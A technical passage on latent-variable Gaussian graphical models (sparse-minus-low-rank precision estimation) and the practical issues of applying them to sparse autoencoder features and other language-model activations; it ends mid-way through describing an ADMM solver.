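The method can work well on models outside the range the theorem covers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated three models with 36 recorded variables. In two of them the graph was a cycle with partial correlations of 0.25 along its edges, and one had two hidden variables while the other had three. The third was a 6 × 6 grid with partial correlations of 0.15 and one hidden variable. Each hidden variable was connected to a random 80% of the recorded ones. For each sample size they ran 50 trials and counted how often the estimate had both the correct signs in $S$ and the correct rank of $L$.

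Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the results agree with the theory because the estimator recovers the true structure given enough samples. Yet none of the three models meets the theory's conditions. With 36 variables, even a perfectly uniform spread gives $\mu\xi$ above 1.3 in each case. The simulations therefore suggest that the conditions, though sufficient for recovery, are far from necessary. They leave the search for necessary conditions to later work.

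Their example with real data shows how uncertain individual edges can be when samples are scarce. They fitted their model to the monthly stock returns of 84 companies over 216 months and obtained five hidden variables and 135 edges. A sparse graph without hidden variables had 646 edges and fitted the sample covariance less closely. Lauritzen and Meinshausen fitted a similar model to the same data, but fixed the rank of $L$ in advance instead of penalising its trace. Their graph had 136 edges, 77 of which were also in the first graph. When they refitted their model to 2,000 bootstrap samples (data sets of the same size drawn with replacement from the original months), only 28 edges appeared in more than half of the fits.

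The two methods agreed more on the strongest edges. Both ranked the same three pairs of companies highest: AT&T and Verizon, Schlumberger and Baker Hughes, and Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The companies in each pair are in the same line of business, as one would hope after removing market-wide influences.

### Does the method need so many samples?

Much of the published discussion was about the requirement that the number of samples $n$ be at least of order $p$, the number of features. Wainwright points out that without hidden variables, the nodewise lasso can recover a graph from about $d\log p$ samples, where $d$ is the largest number of edges at any feature. For 1,000 features with three edges each, that is about 21 samples, ignoring constant factors.

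Candès and Soltanolkotabi consider how well the method does when there are no hidden variables. They take $1/\xi$ to be roughly comparable to $d$, so the theorem's sample requirement becomes about $d^4p$, compared with $d^2\log p$ for methods that assume nothing is hidden. With $d=3$ and 1,000 features, these are 81,000 and 62. The theorem therefore does not show that a researcher can include $L$ when it isn't needed and still do about as well as with the graphical lasso, which would be the ideal result.

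In their rejoinder, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that estimating $L$ accurately in the spectral norm requires a sample of order $p$, since the sample covariance matrix itself has an error of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ in that norm. They also concede that guarding against hidden variables may require more data, since the estimator searches a larger class of models and may need many more than $\log p$ samples to rule hidden variables out.

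For mapping features, though, $S$ matters more than $L$. Giraud and Tsybakov (2012), in their *Discussion*, call $L$ "essentially a nuisance" and note that requiring an accurate $L$ slows the theorem's error rate. The largest entrywise error in the sample covariance is only of order $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$. The rejoinder accepts that $S$ alone might be recoverable from far fewer samples than features, and that the original analysis doesn't rule this out.

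Ren and Zhou (2012), also in a *Discussion*, propose a procedure that can find weaker edges. They first estimate $S$ with a sparse method that ignores hidden variables, and set the estimate's small entries to zero. They then subtract the result from the inverse of the sample covariance and keep only the large eigenvalues of the difference. When the entries in each row of $S$ have a bounded sum, this procedure finds edges of order $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{p/n}$. For 1,000 features and 256,000 samples, that lowers the threshold from about 0.06 to 0.005, ignoring constant factors.

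The improvement requires that no entry of $L$ be larger than about the same threshold, because the first step would wrongly count a larger entry as an edge. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that this forces $L$ to vanish as the sample grows. The objection is fair in theory, but the restriction is less severe when hidden influences are spread across many features. In the 1,000-feature example with eigenvalues of 0.5, no entry of $L$ exceeds 0.005. Simple thresholding may then achieve much of what the full method does, at least until there are enough samples to detect entries of that size.

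Another remedy is to use concave penalties, which shrink large entries less. Wang, Liu and Yuan (2016) do this in *Learning Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Model for Biomolecular Network*, which is aimed at small samples. They argue that these penalties avoid the need for irrepresentability. However, the problem is no longer convex, so their algorithm may stop at a local solution.

### Does the low-rank part help at all?

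Giraud and Tsybakov also tested whether including $L$ improves the estimated graph. They generated random sparse graphs on 30 variables, hid three connected variables chosen at random, and drew 30 samples. Across 100 simulations, a regression-based estimator with a low-rank part recovered edges no better on average than the nodewise lasso.

In their rejoinder, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that the hidden variables in this test may have had few connections. The graphs seem to have had a few highly connected variables and many with few edges, so choosing variables to hide at random would often pick ones with few edges. The method should help most when each hidden variable affects many recorded ones, and they cite a simulation of that kind from another comment, where the method beat the graphical lasso. This explanation is plausible and fits the later finding by Wang, Franks and Oh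 that the low-rank part helps only when hidden influences are strong. But 30 samples is also very little data for 27 recorded variables, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Giraud and Tsybakov also object that there is no way to check whether the assumptions hold for a given data set. According to the rejoinder, $\xi$ and $\mu$ are closely tied to familiar quantities that are easy to compute. That is true when $S$ and $L$ are known, but a researcher has only estimates of them. If the estimated split is wrong, the values of $\xi$ and $\mu$ computed from it may be wrong too.

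Wainwright suggests that recovering the two parts up to a small error may be enough, since real data never follow a sparse-plus-low-rank model exactly. He uses the "spikiness" of $L$, which is $p$ times its largest absolute entry divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This ratio is 1 when all entries are equal in size and $p$ when only one is nonzero. For a hidden variable that affects two features equally, it is $p/2$. A bound on spikiness limits how much of $L$ could be mistaken for edges. In related matrix problems, Wainwright and colleagues had already proved error bounds with one term for sampling noise and another for the ambiguity between the two parts. Network features almost certainly have a few hidden causes that each affect only a small number of features, so a bound of this kind is a more realistic guarantee than exact recovery.

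### Recovery when $L$ has mixed signs

In October 2026, Peng and Shen gave new answers to several of these questions for a wider model. The four-feature example showed that conditioning on a combination of features can give the low-rank correction negative eigenvalues. Their estimator therefore drops the requirement that $L$ be positive semidefinite and penalises the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It also gives less weight to extreme samples and can use prior knowledge about the shape of the hidden effects.

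Their main theorem guarantees a unique solution with no false edges and the correct sign for every sufficiently strong edge. The estimated $L$ has the correct rank and the correct numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues (its inertia). They also prove a form of identifiability, in which at most one split of $K$ satisfies the theorem's structural conditions for a given ratio of the two penalties.

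Those conditions again involve the Fisher information, but Peng and Shen give simpler ones that imply them. In the basic version of the method, two requirements suffice:

- $16(d+1)\xi\le1$, where $d$ is the largest number of edges at any feature.
- The covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. For features scaled to variance 1, it is enough that each feature's correlations with all the others add up to at most 0.01 in absolute value.

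The first condition is milder than the limit of 1/54. With three edges per feature and one evenly spread hidden variable, about 16,400 features are enough to satisfy it. The second condition excludes almost every real data set, since a single correlation of 0.02 violates it. Peng and Shen extend the result to models close to any model known to satisfy the conditions, but this does not help a researcher who has no such model to start from.

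Their limits on what any method could achieve are more useful. When the hidden effects are weak, recovering the inertia reliably takes more than $p/(16\nu_{\min}^2)$ samples, where $\nu_{\min}$ is the absolute value of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $L$. So learning which kinds of hidden effect are present does require a sample size proportional to $p$. The limit for edges is much lower. No method can reliably recover the graph if its weakest edges are below $\tfrac14\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, which is the same order that Ren and Zhou's procedure achieves under its restrictions.

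The guarantee for Peng and Shen's own estimator requires far more samples than these limits. The number required grows roughly as $p^2$, and they attribute the excess to their proof. In their simulations, a few samples per feature were enough. With three hidden directions and 5% of the samples replaced by outliers, the estimator found the correct rank and inertia half the time at about 270 samples for 50 features, 360 for 100 and 470 for 200. These results relied on a correct hint that the hidden effects vary smoothly along an ordering of the features. Without the hint, the estimator needed about 40% more samples.

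When both signs were present, allowing for both reduced the error substantially. On clean data with 100 features, the relative error in $K$ levelled off at about 0.30 for methods without a low-rank part and at about 0.15 for the original method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The new estimator's error kept falling and reached 0.08 at 3,200 samples.

### What would break the conditions in a network

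A hub, which is a feature with edges to many others, makes $\mu$ large. Its edges fill one row and one column of $S$, a pattern that has rank two however many edges there are, so it resembles a hidden effect. If a hub has 400 edges and the other features are connected only to it, $\mu$ is 21. The condition $\mu\xi<1/2$ then requires more than 7,000 features, even with only one evenly spread hidden variable. In Peng and Shen's simulations with 100 features, 400 samples and 10% outliers, graphs with hubs were the hardest for every method. Their estimator's F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges found, was 0.70 on those graphs and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the others. An SAE feature that fires on a large share of tokens could be such a hub. Leaving it out of the recorded set would turn it into a broad hidden variable, which the method handles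 better.

Hidden influences that act on only a few features cause the opposite problem, by pushing $\xi$ towards 1. If the features are individual neurons and something upstream drives just three of them, the estimate will probably show edges between all three. Whether an influence is concentrated also depends on the choice of features. Topic may affect thousands of neurons slightly but only a handful of SAE features, because SAE features are sparse.

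Families of similar features, which could include the weekday features mentioned earlier, are risky for the same reason as the group of ten above. If seven such features tend to exclude one another, $S$ has positive entries for all 21 pairs, which correspond to negative partial correlations. The original method cannot replace these entries with a hidden variable, because $L$ would need a negative eigenvalue. Peng and Shen's version can, so its extra flexibility also makes this group ambiguous.

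The limit on the number of hidden variables may be the hardest condition to meet. A researcher who selects 1,000 features from a dictionary of 32,768 leaves out 31,768 possible hidden variables. If their combined effect has 100 independent directions of similar strength, $\xi$ is about 0.6 even when the effect is spread perfectly uniformly, and $\mu\xi<1/2$ fails for every graph. The low-rank assumption is reasonable only if a few broad influences, such as topic and position, account for most of what the omitted features share with the recorded ones.

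## Choosing the features and preparing their covariance

The estimator takes a covariance matrix as input, so anyone applying it to a network must first decide what to measure and on which text. These decisions can add or remove edges in the estimated graph.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Edges depend on the choice of axes. For example, two independent quantities with variances 1 and 3 have no edge between them, but their sum and difference, which carry the same information, have a correlation of −0.5 and therefore an edge. In general, if an invertible matrix $A$ turns the features $x$ into $y=Ax$, the precision matrix changes from $K$ to $A^{-\top}KA^{-1}$. The low-rank part $L$ keeps its rank, so the number of hidden variables stays the same, but $S$ usually loses its zeros.

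This matters most for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. If we rotate that vector and rotate the weights that read and write it to match, the network's outputs stay the same. An edge between two residual-stream coordinates is therefore weak evidence about computation. Principal components don't help because they are uncorrelated by construction and so have no edges. Independent component analysis, which *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies to three language models, has the same problem. It first rescales the activations to remove all correlations, then looks for the least Gaussian directions. A covariance matrix does not capture any dependence that remains.

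Neurons are arguably more natural axes, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each one separately and rotating the axes would change the result. But if each neuron mixes many concepts, a single dependency between two concepts spreads over many pairs of neurons, so $S$ is unlikely to be sparse.

That leaves SAE features as the most plausible candidates. Liu and Han found that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, which suggests that they are not arbitrary axes. The features still depend on the dictionary, however. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to two effects that may grow with dictionary size. In splitting, a broad feature breaks into narrower ones, and in absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the activity of a general one. Both would alter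 the graph even if the language model stayed the same.

### What the SAE leaves unreconstructed

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that an SAE with $W$ features fails to explain:

$$0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Such figures are hard to compare across papers because, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers have used "dark matter" for several different quantities. The choice of denominator alone can greatly change the figure. In the Qwen-2.5-7B case described earlier, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* puts the understatement at a factor of about 890.

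Some of the remainder may be impossible for any sparse code to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations whose variation is spread evenly over $m$ orthogonal directions. A TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero, recovers at most about $k\log m/m$ of that variation. With $k=64$ and $m=4{,}096$, this limit is about 13%, and the rest of the variation stays in the error.

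The SAE's reconstruction error is a candidate hidden variable because the encoder takes the whole activation as input, including the part the decoder fails to rebuild, and variation in that part can change several features together. Unlike most hidden variables, this error can be computed exactly, by subtracting the SAE's output from the activation. As a precaution, researchers can add the error's first few principal components to the recorded variables and see which edges disappear.

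If most of the error's variance lies in a handful of directions, a few components can absorb it, and so can $L$. Neither remedy would work if the variance were spread evenly over thousands of directions, because that would violate the low-rank assumption. The eigenvalues of the error's covariance matrix are quick to compute and should reveal this problem early.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

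Some SAE features are dense. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training creates these features, they removed the subspace spanned by them from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect, so dense features seem to reflect something in the network.

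Some features track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. It is probably better to regress the other features on these position features than to keep the position features as potential hubs.

Many dense features also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that two features encode one line. If one feature equals a standard Gaussian variable $z$ when $z$ is positive, the other equals $-z$ when $z$ is negative, and each is zero otherwise, their correlation is −0.47. The resulting edge only reflects the fact that $z$ can't be positive and negative at once. Replacing the pair with their difference recovers $z$ and removes the edge.

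Sun and colleagues describe a third, more difficult group of features, found in the middle layers, that seem to mark whichever idea is active in the current text. They steered the model along pairs of these features and had a language model judge which feature's examples each completion resembled. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. If a feature's meaning changes from one document to the next, an edge estimated over thousands of documents averages over relationships that may have nothing in common.

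### When the precision matrix does not exist

A covariance matrix has an inverse only if no feature is an exact linear function of the others. Neural network features violate this condition in several ways.

The simplest way to get a singular covariance matrix is to take more linear readouts than the activation has dimensions. If $W$ is a matrix of readout weights and the activation $a$ has $d$ dimensions, the readouts $Wa$ have covariance $W\Sigma_aW^{\top}$, whose rank is at most $d$. An SAE's encoder computes one such readout per feature, called its pre-activation, and then applies a threshold. With 32,768 pre-activations from a 4,096-dimensional activation, at least 28,672 eigenvalues of the covariance are zero. Thresholding is nonlinear, so the covariance of the features themselves can have rank greater than $d$, but any feature that never fires in the sample has zero variance and must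 be removed.

LayerNorm, a normalisation step in models such as GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one and then divides by their standard deviation. The resulting coordinates sum to zero, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping one coordinate restores the inverse but can produce strong partial correlations among the rest. Suppose the $d$ coordinates were independent with variance 1 before the subtraction. Afterwards each pair has a correlation of $-1/(d-1)$, or about −0.001 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small. But once we drop one coordinate, the precision matrix of the others is the identity plus a matrix of ones, and every pair has a partial correlation of −0.5, whatever the value of $d$. This is because, with all the other coordinates held fixed, the pair and the dropped coordinate must have a constant sum, so when one rises the others tend to fall.

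That matrix of ones has rank one but the opposite sign to $L$, so only Peng and Shen's version could represent it. An easier solution is to record the activations before LayerNorm. Models that use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting their mean, don't have this problem.

The architecture also produces exact sums. Engels and colleagues write each residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 as the sum of the previous layer's vector, the normalised attention output and the feed-forward block's output. Recording all four vectors in full makes one redundant.

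Combining a layer's complete inputs with its neurons is nearly as bad. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear regression on the inputs may explain nearly all of its variance. For a feature scaled to variance 1, $K_{ii}=1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of its variance that the other features explain. At $R^2=0.999$ this is 1,000, and small sampling errors in $\hat\Sigma$ become large errors in $K$. The complete inputs also determine every neuron exactly, so no dependence between neurons remains after conditioning on them. The graphical lasso will still return a matrix in all these cases because its penalty keeps the entries finite. A researcher should therefore check the smallest eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ before running it.

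A few extreme tokens can cause similar trouble. The factor of 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B implies that one direction holds about 99.9% of the activation variance. Liu and Han divide each activation by its length to limit the influence of tokens with very large activations. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, their algorithm then fully converged at eight of the twelve layers, up from two. Dividing by length should help a covariance estimate for the same reason, although it discards any information in the length.

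### Tokens from one document are not independent

Tokens are far from independent, although the recovery theorems assume independence. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two language models by projecting each activation onto the space spanned by the activations at earlier tokens in the same text. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection explained up to 80% of the variance. Any 500 directions would explain some of the variance, but the activations also had much more structure over time than artificial data built to have constant statistics.

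A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose two features are unrelated to each other, and each feature's values at any two tokens of the same document have a correlation of $\rho$. The products that go into their sample covariance then have a correlation of $\rho^2$, and $m$ tokens from one document are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent ones. The table applies this formula to two real sampling plans. Engels and colleagues took about 247,000 tokens from 300 passages. Liu and Han took a million from a collection of 10,000 documents.

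| Sample | Tokens per document | Effective sample if $\rho=0.1$ | Effective sample if $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247,000 tokens, 300 passages | 824 | 27,000 | 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 tokens, 10,000 documents | about 100 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Neither group was estimating a graph, and 300 passages may have been plenty for their purposes. Graph estimation works much better with a few tokens from each of many documents than with every token from a few documents. If each document contributes only one token, the samples are as independent as the documents are.

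Averaging each feature over a document also gives one sample per document, but it changes the graph. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, using measurements pooled from many cells. Sums of independent Gaussian samples have the same conditional independences as the samples themselves. This generally isn't true for other distributions, where adding two samples can be enough to remove those independences.

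Lubana and colleagues also found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text, and that their correlations with earlier tokens depend on position. Pooling all positions therefore averages several different covariance matrices. If only the features' means shift with position, the shift acts like one more hidden variable, and regressing on position removes most of it. If the covariances change, the inverse of their average may not be sparse even when the precision matrix at each position is. Restricting the sample to a narrow range of positions avoids this problem.

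Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part that is not. A graph fitted to the new part would already exclude much slow-moving context, such as topic, so $L$ would have less to account for. However, that graph could not be used to study the features that represent this context.

### Selecting text by what the model does

Researchers often study a behaviour by collecting text in which it occurs. He et al., for example, look for refusal features in activations from the tokens of a refusal. This is a sensible way to find candidate features, but a covariance matrix computed only from refusals can produce edges that are artifacts of the selection.

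Suppose two independent features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, both push the model towards refusing, and it refuses when their sum is positive. Among the refusals, the features have a correlation of −0.47, because when one is low, the other must be high for the model to refuse. Using only refusals selects inputs by the sum of the features, as in the earlier example, but here the selection looks like an ordinary choice of data set. Sampling prompts by their content and keeping all the model's answers, whether or not it refuses, avoids the problem.

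### What a zero means when features rarely fire

He et al. trained SAEs with an average of 80 or 160 active features per token, out of about 16,000 or 65,000. The average feature therefore fires on between 0.1% and 1% of tokens, so feature activations are far from the Gaussian variables in Chandrasekaran et al.'s model.

Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, show what can go wrong with on-off variables. They use the Ising model, in which the probability of a pattern $x$ of zeros and ones is proportional to

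$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\theta_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}x_ix_j\Bigr).$$

Variables $i$ and $j$ are conditionally independent given the rest exactly when $\theta_{ij}=0$. Loh and Wainwright link four binary variables in a chain, with $\theta_i=0.1$ and $\theta_{ij}=2$ for each link, and the precision matrix has zeros for the unlinked pairs. When they close the chain into a ring, the matrix has no zeros. They prove that the precision matrix is reliable for binary variables when the graph is a tree (a graph without loops), and warn that Gaussian methods are generally inconsistent on most other graphs.

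The false entries are much smaller than the true ones. In the ring, opposite variables have a partial correlation of 0.003, compared with 0.10 for neighbours, but these variables are on 98% of the time. Setting $\theta_i=-5$ and $\theta_{ij}=3$ gives variables that fire on 0.9% of tokens, which is closer to an SAE. The false partial correlation then rises to 0.016, against 0.14 for a true link. With 256,000 independent samples, the smallest detectable edge is around 0.005, so a researcher would find the false edge. These results are consistent with the binary simulation by Yatsenko and colleagues, where the Gaussian estimators kept their ranking, and suggest giving little weight to the faintest edges.

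Rare firing also limits what any method can learn. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens should fire together about once in a sample of 256,000 tokens. It is therefore practically impossible to tell whether two such features avoid each other, because zero joint firings is too close to the one expected by chance. Positive correlations are easier to detect but fragile. Each joint firing adds about 0.002 to the correlation between the on-off indicators, so ten in one unusual document can create a correlation of nearly 0.02. If both features fire on 1% of tokens, chance alone gives about 26 joint firings, so a minimum firing rate of around 1% is a reasonable first filter.

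### Replacing the covariance with rank correlations

The smallest fix is to keep the Gaussian method and transform its input. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, assume that the variables become jointly Gaussian after a smooth increasing transformation of each one. This is a Gaussian copula model. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) explains that the transformations preserve the graph because they are one-to-one, so knowing a variable is the same as knowing its transformed value.

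We don't need to know the transformations, because they don't affect ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ compares, across all pairs of samples, how often two variables move in the same direction with how often they move in opposite directions. For continuous variables, the correlation after transformation is $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (2012) proves that graphs estimated this way converge at the best possible rate, so the method loses little even when the data are Gaussian. The resulting matrix can go into any estimator of a precision matrix, as *High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data* (2014) notes, so it can go into the sparse-minus-low-rank one.

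This would suit neurons with smooth, skewed distributions. It fails for SAE features, because no one-to-one transformation can spread a pile of identical zeros into a bell curve. Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, extend the model to such data by treating a zero as a continuous value that fell below a threshold. Their procedure has four steps:

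1. Compute Kendall's $\tau$ for every pair of features.
2. Estimate each feature's threshold from its share of zeros. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens has a threshold 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Find the correlation that would produce the observed $\tau$ given the two thresholds.
4. Replace the resulting matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one, and mix in 1% of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse.

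The largest error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, as it does for an ordinary covariance matrix of Gaussian data. But the proof assumes a fixed bound on the thresholds, and the constant in this rate depends on that bound. Very rare features have extreme thresholds, so they are the hardest case here too.

The model describes how some SAEs actually compute their features. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that He and colleagues train, a feature equals its pre-activation when that exceeds a learned threshold and is zero otherwise. Anyone running the SAE can save the pre-activations, including those below the threshold, so a researcher could use them directly instead of reconstructing them with the copula, provided there are fewer of them than the activation has dimensions. However, these are linear readouts again. The graph would mostly describe how they vary when neither feature fires,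 and the network's use of those small values may have little to do with the concepts that the features represent.

The graph of the underlying values also differs from the graph of the features. Even if A and C are independent given the exact value of B, they can be dependent given only that B was below its threshold. Roy and Dunson (2020) make this objection to copulas for discrete data generally in *Nonparametric graphical model for counts*. Finally, the truncated copula uses one correlation for both how often two features fire together and how their strengths are related when they do. One can test this assumption by estimating the correlation separately from each and comparing the two estimates.

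### Modelling on and off directly

A second remedy drops the strengths and models only which features fire. Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data*, add hidden variables to the Ising model. Their application was a personality questionnaire, where a few traits explain most of the answers and a sparse graph accounts for leftover links, such as two questions with similar wording. Integrating out the Gaussian hidden variables gives

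$$P(x)\propto\exp\left(\tfrac12x^{\top}(S+L)x\right),$$

with $L$ positive semidefinite and of low rank. The plus sign is only a difference of convention, because the Gaussian density has a minus sign in front of its precision matrix. In both models, a hidden variable that raises two features makes them more likely to be high together. The difference that matters is that $S+L$ is not the inverse of the covariance matrix, so no preparation of $\hat\Sigma$ can turn the Gaussian method into this one.

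Computing the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 takes a sum over $2^p$ patterns. Chen and colleagues avoid it by using the probability of each feature given all the others, which is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(x_j=1\mid\text{rest})}{P(x_j=0\mid\text{rest})}=\tfrac12(S+L)_{jj}+\sum_{i\ne j}(S+L)_{ji}\,x_i .$$

They multiply these probabilities together and penalise $S$ and $L$ much as before, which keeps the problem convex.

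Their theory covers the case where the number of samples grows while the number of variables stays fixed. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (Nussbaum and Giesen, 2019) proves recovery of both the graph and the rank of $L$ when the numbers of recorded and hidden variables grow too. The proof follows that of Chandrasekaran and colleagues and needs similar conditions, so the same ambiguities between $S$ and $L$ remain. The estimator in this proof uses the full likelihood, so it is practical only for small $p$.

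Of the available remedies, this one best matches the problem of SAE features with unrecorded causes. It assumes that the hidden variables are Gaussian given the firing pattern, and it can't detect a dependency that affects only how strongly features fire.

### Keeping firing and strength apart

McDavid and colleagues developed a hurdle model for gene activity in single cells, where many genes read exactly zero. Let $y$ hold the measured values and let $v$ mark which of them are nonzero. The log density is, up to a constant,

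$$v^{\top}Gv+v^{\top}Hy-\tfrac12y^{\top}Ky .$$

Here $G$ describes which features fire together, $H$ describes how the firing of one feature changes the strength of another, and $K$ relates the strengths of two features that are both on. (This $H$ is not the hidden-variable block from the earlier sections.) Two features are conditionally independent only if their entries in all three matrices are zero. To fit the model, McDavid and colleagues regress each variable on the others with a penalty that keeps or removes all the coefficients for a pair together. Known influences, such as position in the text, can enter as extra predictors.

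They doubt that thresholding explains the zeros in their data, partly because the logarithms of the positive values are roughly symmetric and don't look like the upper tail of a bell curve. In their simulations, the hurdle model found edges with greater sensitivity than existing methods, even when the data departed from its assumptions. The model assumes that the nonzero values are Gaussian given the firing pattern, so SAE activations would probably need a logarithm or similar transformation first. *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) notes that little research has compared the truncated copula with hurdle models, so there is little independent evidence on which to prefer.

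The hurdle model has no hidden variables, but they are easy to add in theory. Suppose $r$ independent Gaussian hidden variables act on firing through a matrix $A$ and on strength through a matrix $B$. Integrating them out adds $\tfrac12\lVert Av+By\rVert^2$ to the log density, which turns $G$ into $G+\tfrac12A^{\top}A$, $H$ into $H+A^{\top}B$ and $K$ into $K-B^{\top}B$. Each matrix becomes a sparse part plus or minus a part of rank at most $r$, and the new $K$ has exactly the form $S-L$. Estimating all three together would take more data than fitting the Gaussian model. The scarcity of joint firings would affect $K$ most, because only tokens where both features fire provide information about it.

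### Competition for places in a TopK SAE

A TopK SAE keeps $k$ features active on each input, so when one feature enters the top $k$, another drops out. If all $p$ features are interchangeable, their on-off indicators have a pairwise correlation of $-1/(p-1)$ for any $k$. This is −0.5 with three features and negligible in a dictionary of 32,768.

As with LayerNorm, the partial correlations can be much larger. The $p$ indicators add up to $k$, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, and dropping one feature gives every remaining pair a partial correlation of −0.5. Recording only a subset of the features weakens this effect. Suppose features would fire independently without the limit, and let $\omega$ be the total variance of the omitted indicators. The limit then adds approximately $1/\omega$ to every entry of the precision matrix of the recorded indicators. If $k=64$ and the omitted features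 account for half the firing, $\omega$ is about 32. Two features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens then get a partial correlation of about −0.00006, while two that each fire on half of all tokens get about −0.008.

Like the LayerNorm term, this constant addition has the wrong sign for the original method. For binary data, Nussbaum and Giesen describe a variant that replaces $L$ with the difference of two positive semidefinite matrices, which allows both signs. But competition over the total number of places looks too weak to matter for most SAE features.

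Competition between similar features could be much stronger. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE reconstructs well, but $k$ is no larger than the number of directions in which the activations vary locally, then some neighbouring activations must use different sets of features. The weekday features, for example, would then tend to replace one another and have strongly negative partial correlations. A JumpReLU SAE lets the number of active features vary from token to token, but its training loss still penalizes each active feature, so training also favours using one member of a family at a time.

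## Solving the convex program, and what to do with too many features

Given a covariance matrix and chosen penalties, fitting the model is a convex optimisation problem. A laptop from 2012 could solve it for 1,000 features in about a minute. But the time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of features, so fitting a complete SAE dictionary requires powerful hardware or an approximation.

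### What the program minimises

Solvers usually minimise the negative of the objective that Chandrasekaran and colleagues maximise:

$$\min_{S,L}\;\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\hat\Sigma(S-L)\bigr)-\log\det(S-L)+\lambda\bigl(\gamma\lVert S\rVert_1+\operatorname{tr}L\bigr)$$

again with $S-L$ positive definite and $L$ positive semidefinite.

The first two terms are the negative Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants. With $K=S-L$, the trace term is the sample average of $x^{\top}Kx$, which favours a small $K$. The log-determinant term has the opposite effect, because it grows without limit as $K$ approaches a singular matrix. Without the penalties, their sum is smallest at $K=\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, if that inverse exists.

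The penalty would ideally use the number of edges in $S$ and the rank of $L$, but neither is convex, so it uses convex substitutes, the sum of absolute values and the trace. The whole problem is then convex, because $-\log\det$ is convex, the first trace term is linear and both constraints define convex sets.

The convex program can have more than one best split. The likelihood term depends only on $K = S-L$ and is strictly convex in it, so the fitted $K$ is unique, but two splits of that $K$ can tie for the lowest penalty. This happens in the earlier group of ten connected features when $\gamma$ is exactly 1/8.

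The conditions for a minimum give a useful check on any solution. Let $W=(S-L)^{-1}$ be the fitted covariance matrix. At the minimum:

- Every entry of $W$ is within $\lambda\gamma$ of the matching entry of $\hat\Sigma$, and the gap is exactly $\lambda\gamma$ wherever $S$ is nonzero.
- No eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma-W$ is larger than $\lambda$, and the directions in which $L$ acts have an eigenvalue of exactly $\lambda$.

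The graphical lasso imposes only the entrywise condition. A researcher can therefore run it first, with penalty $\lambda\gamma$, and compute the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma-W$. If that eigenvalue is at most $\lambda$, the graphical lasso solution, with $L=0$, also solves the full problem.

In the four-feature example, with the exact covariance matrix, $\lambda=0.05$ and $\gamma=1$, the graphical lasso returns all six edges. The check fails because the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma-W$ is 0.10, which is above 0.05. The full program returns only the true edge, though the penalties shrink $S_{12}$ from its true value of −0.3 to about −0.23. The estimated $L$ has rank one, with entries between 0.13 and 0.17, compared with a true value of 0.16.

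### Updating one matrix at a time

General-purpose solvers can handle this problem, but specialised ones are much faster. *Alternating Direction Methods for Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Model Selection* (Ma, Xue and Zou, 2012) uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easy ones and gradually forces their solutions to agree. The paper introduces a third matrix $R$, which must equal $S-L$ at the end, so that the likelihood depends only on $R$, one penalty only on $S$, and the other only on $L$.

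A matrix $\Lambda$ keeps a running record of the disagreement between $R$ and $S-L$. The number $\eta>0$ sets how strongly the algorithm penalises that disagreement (a smaller $\eta$ penalises it more), and $c$ is a step size, which Ma, Xue and Zou set to 0.6. Each iteration has five steps:

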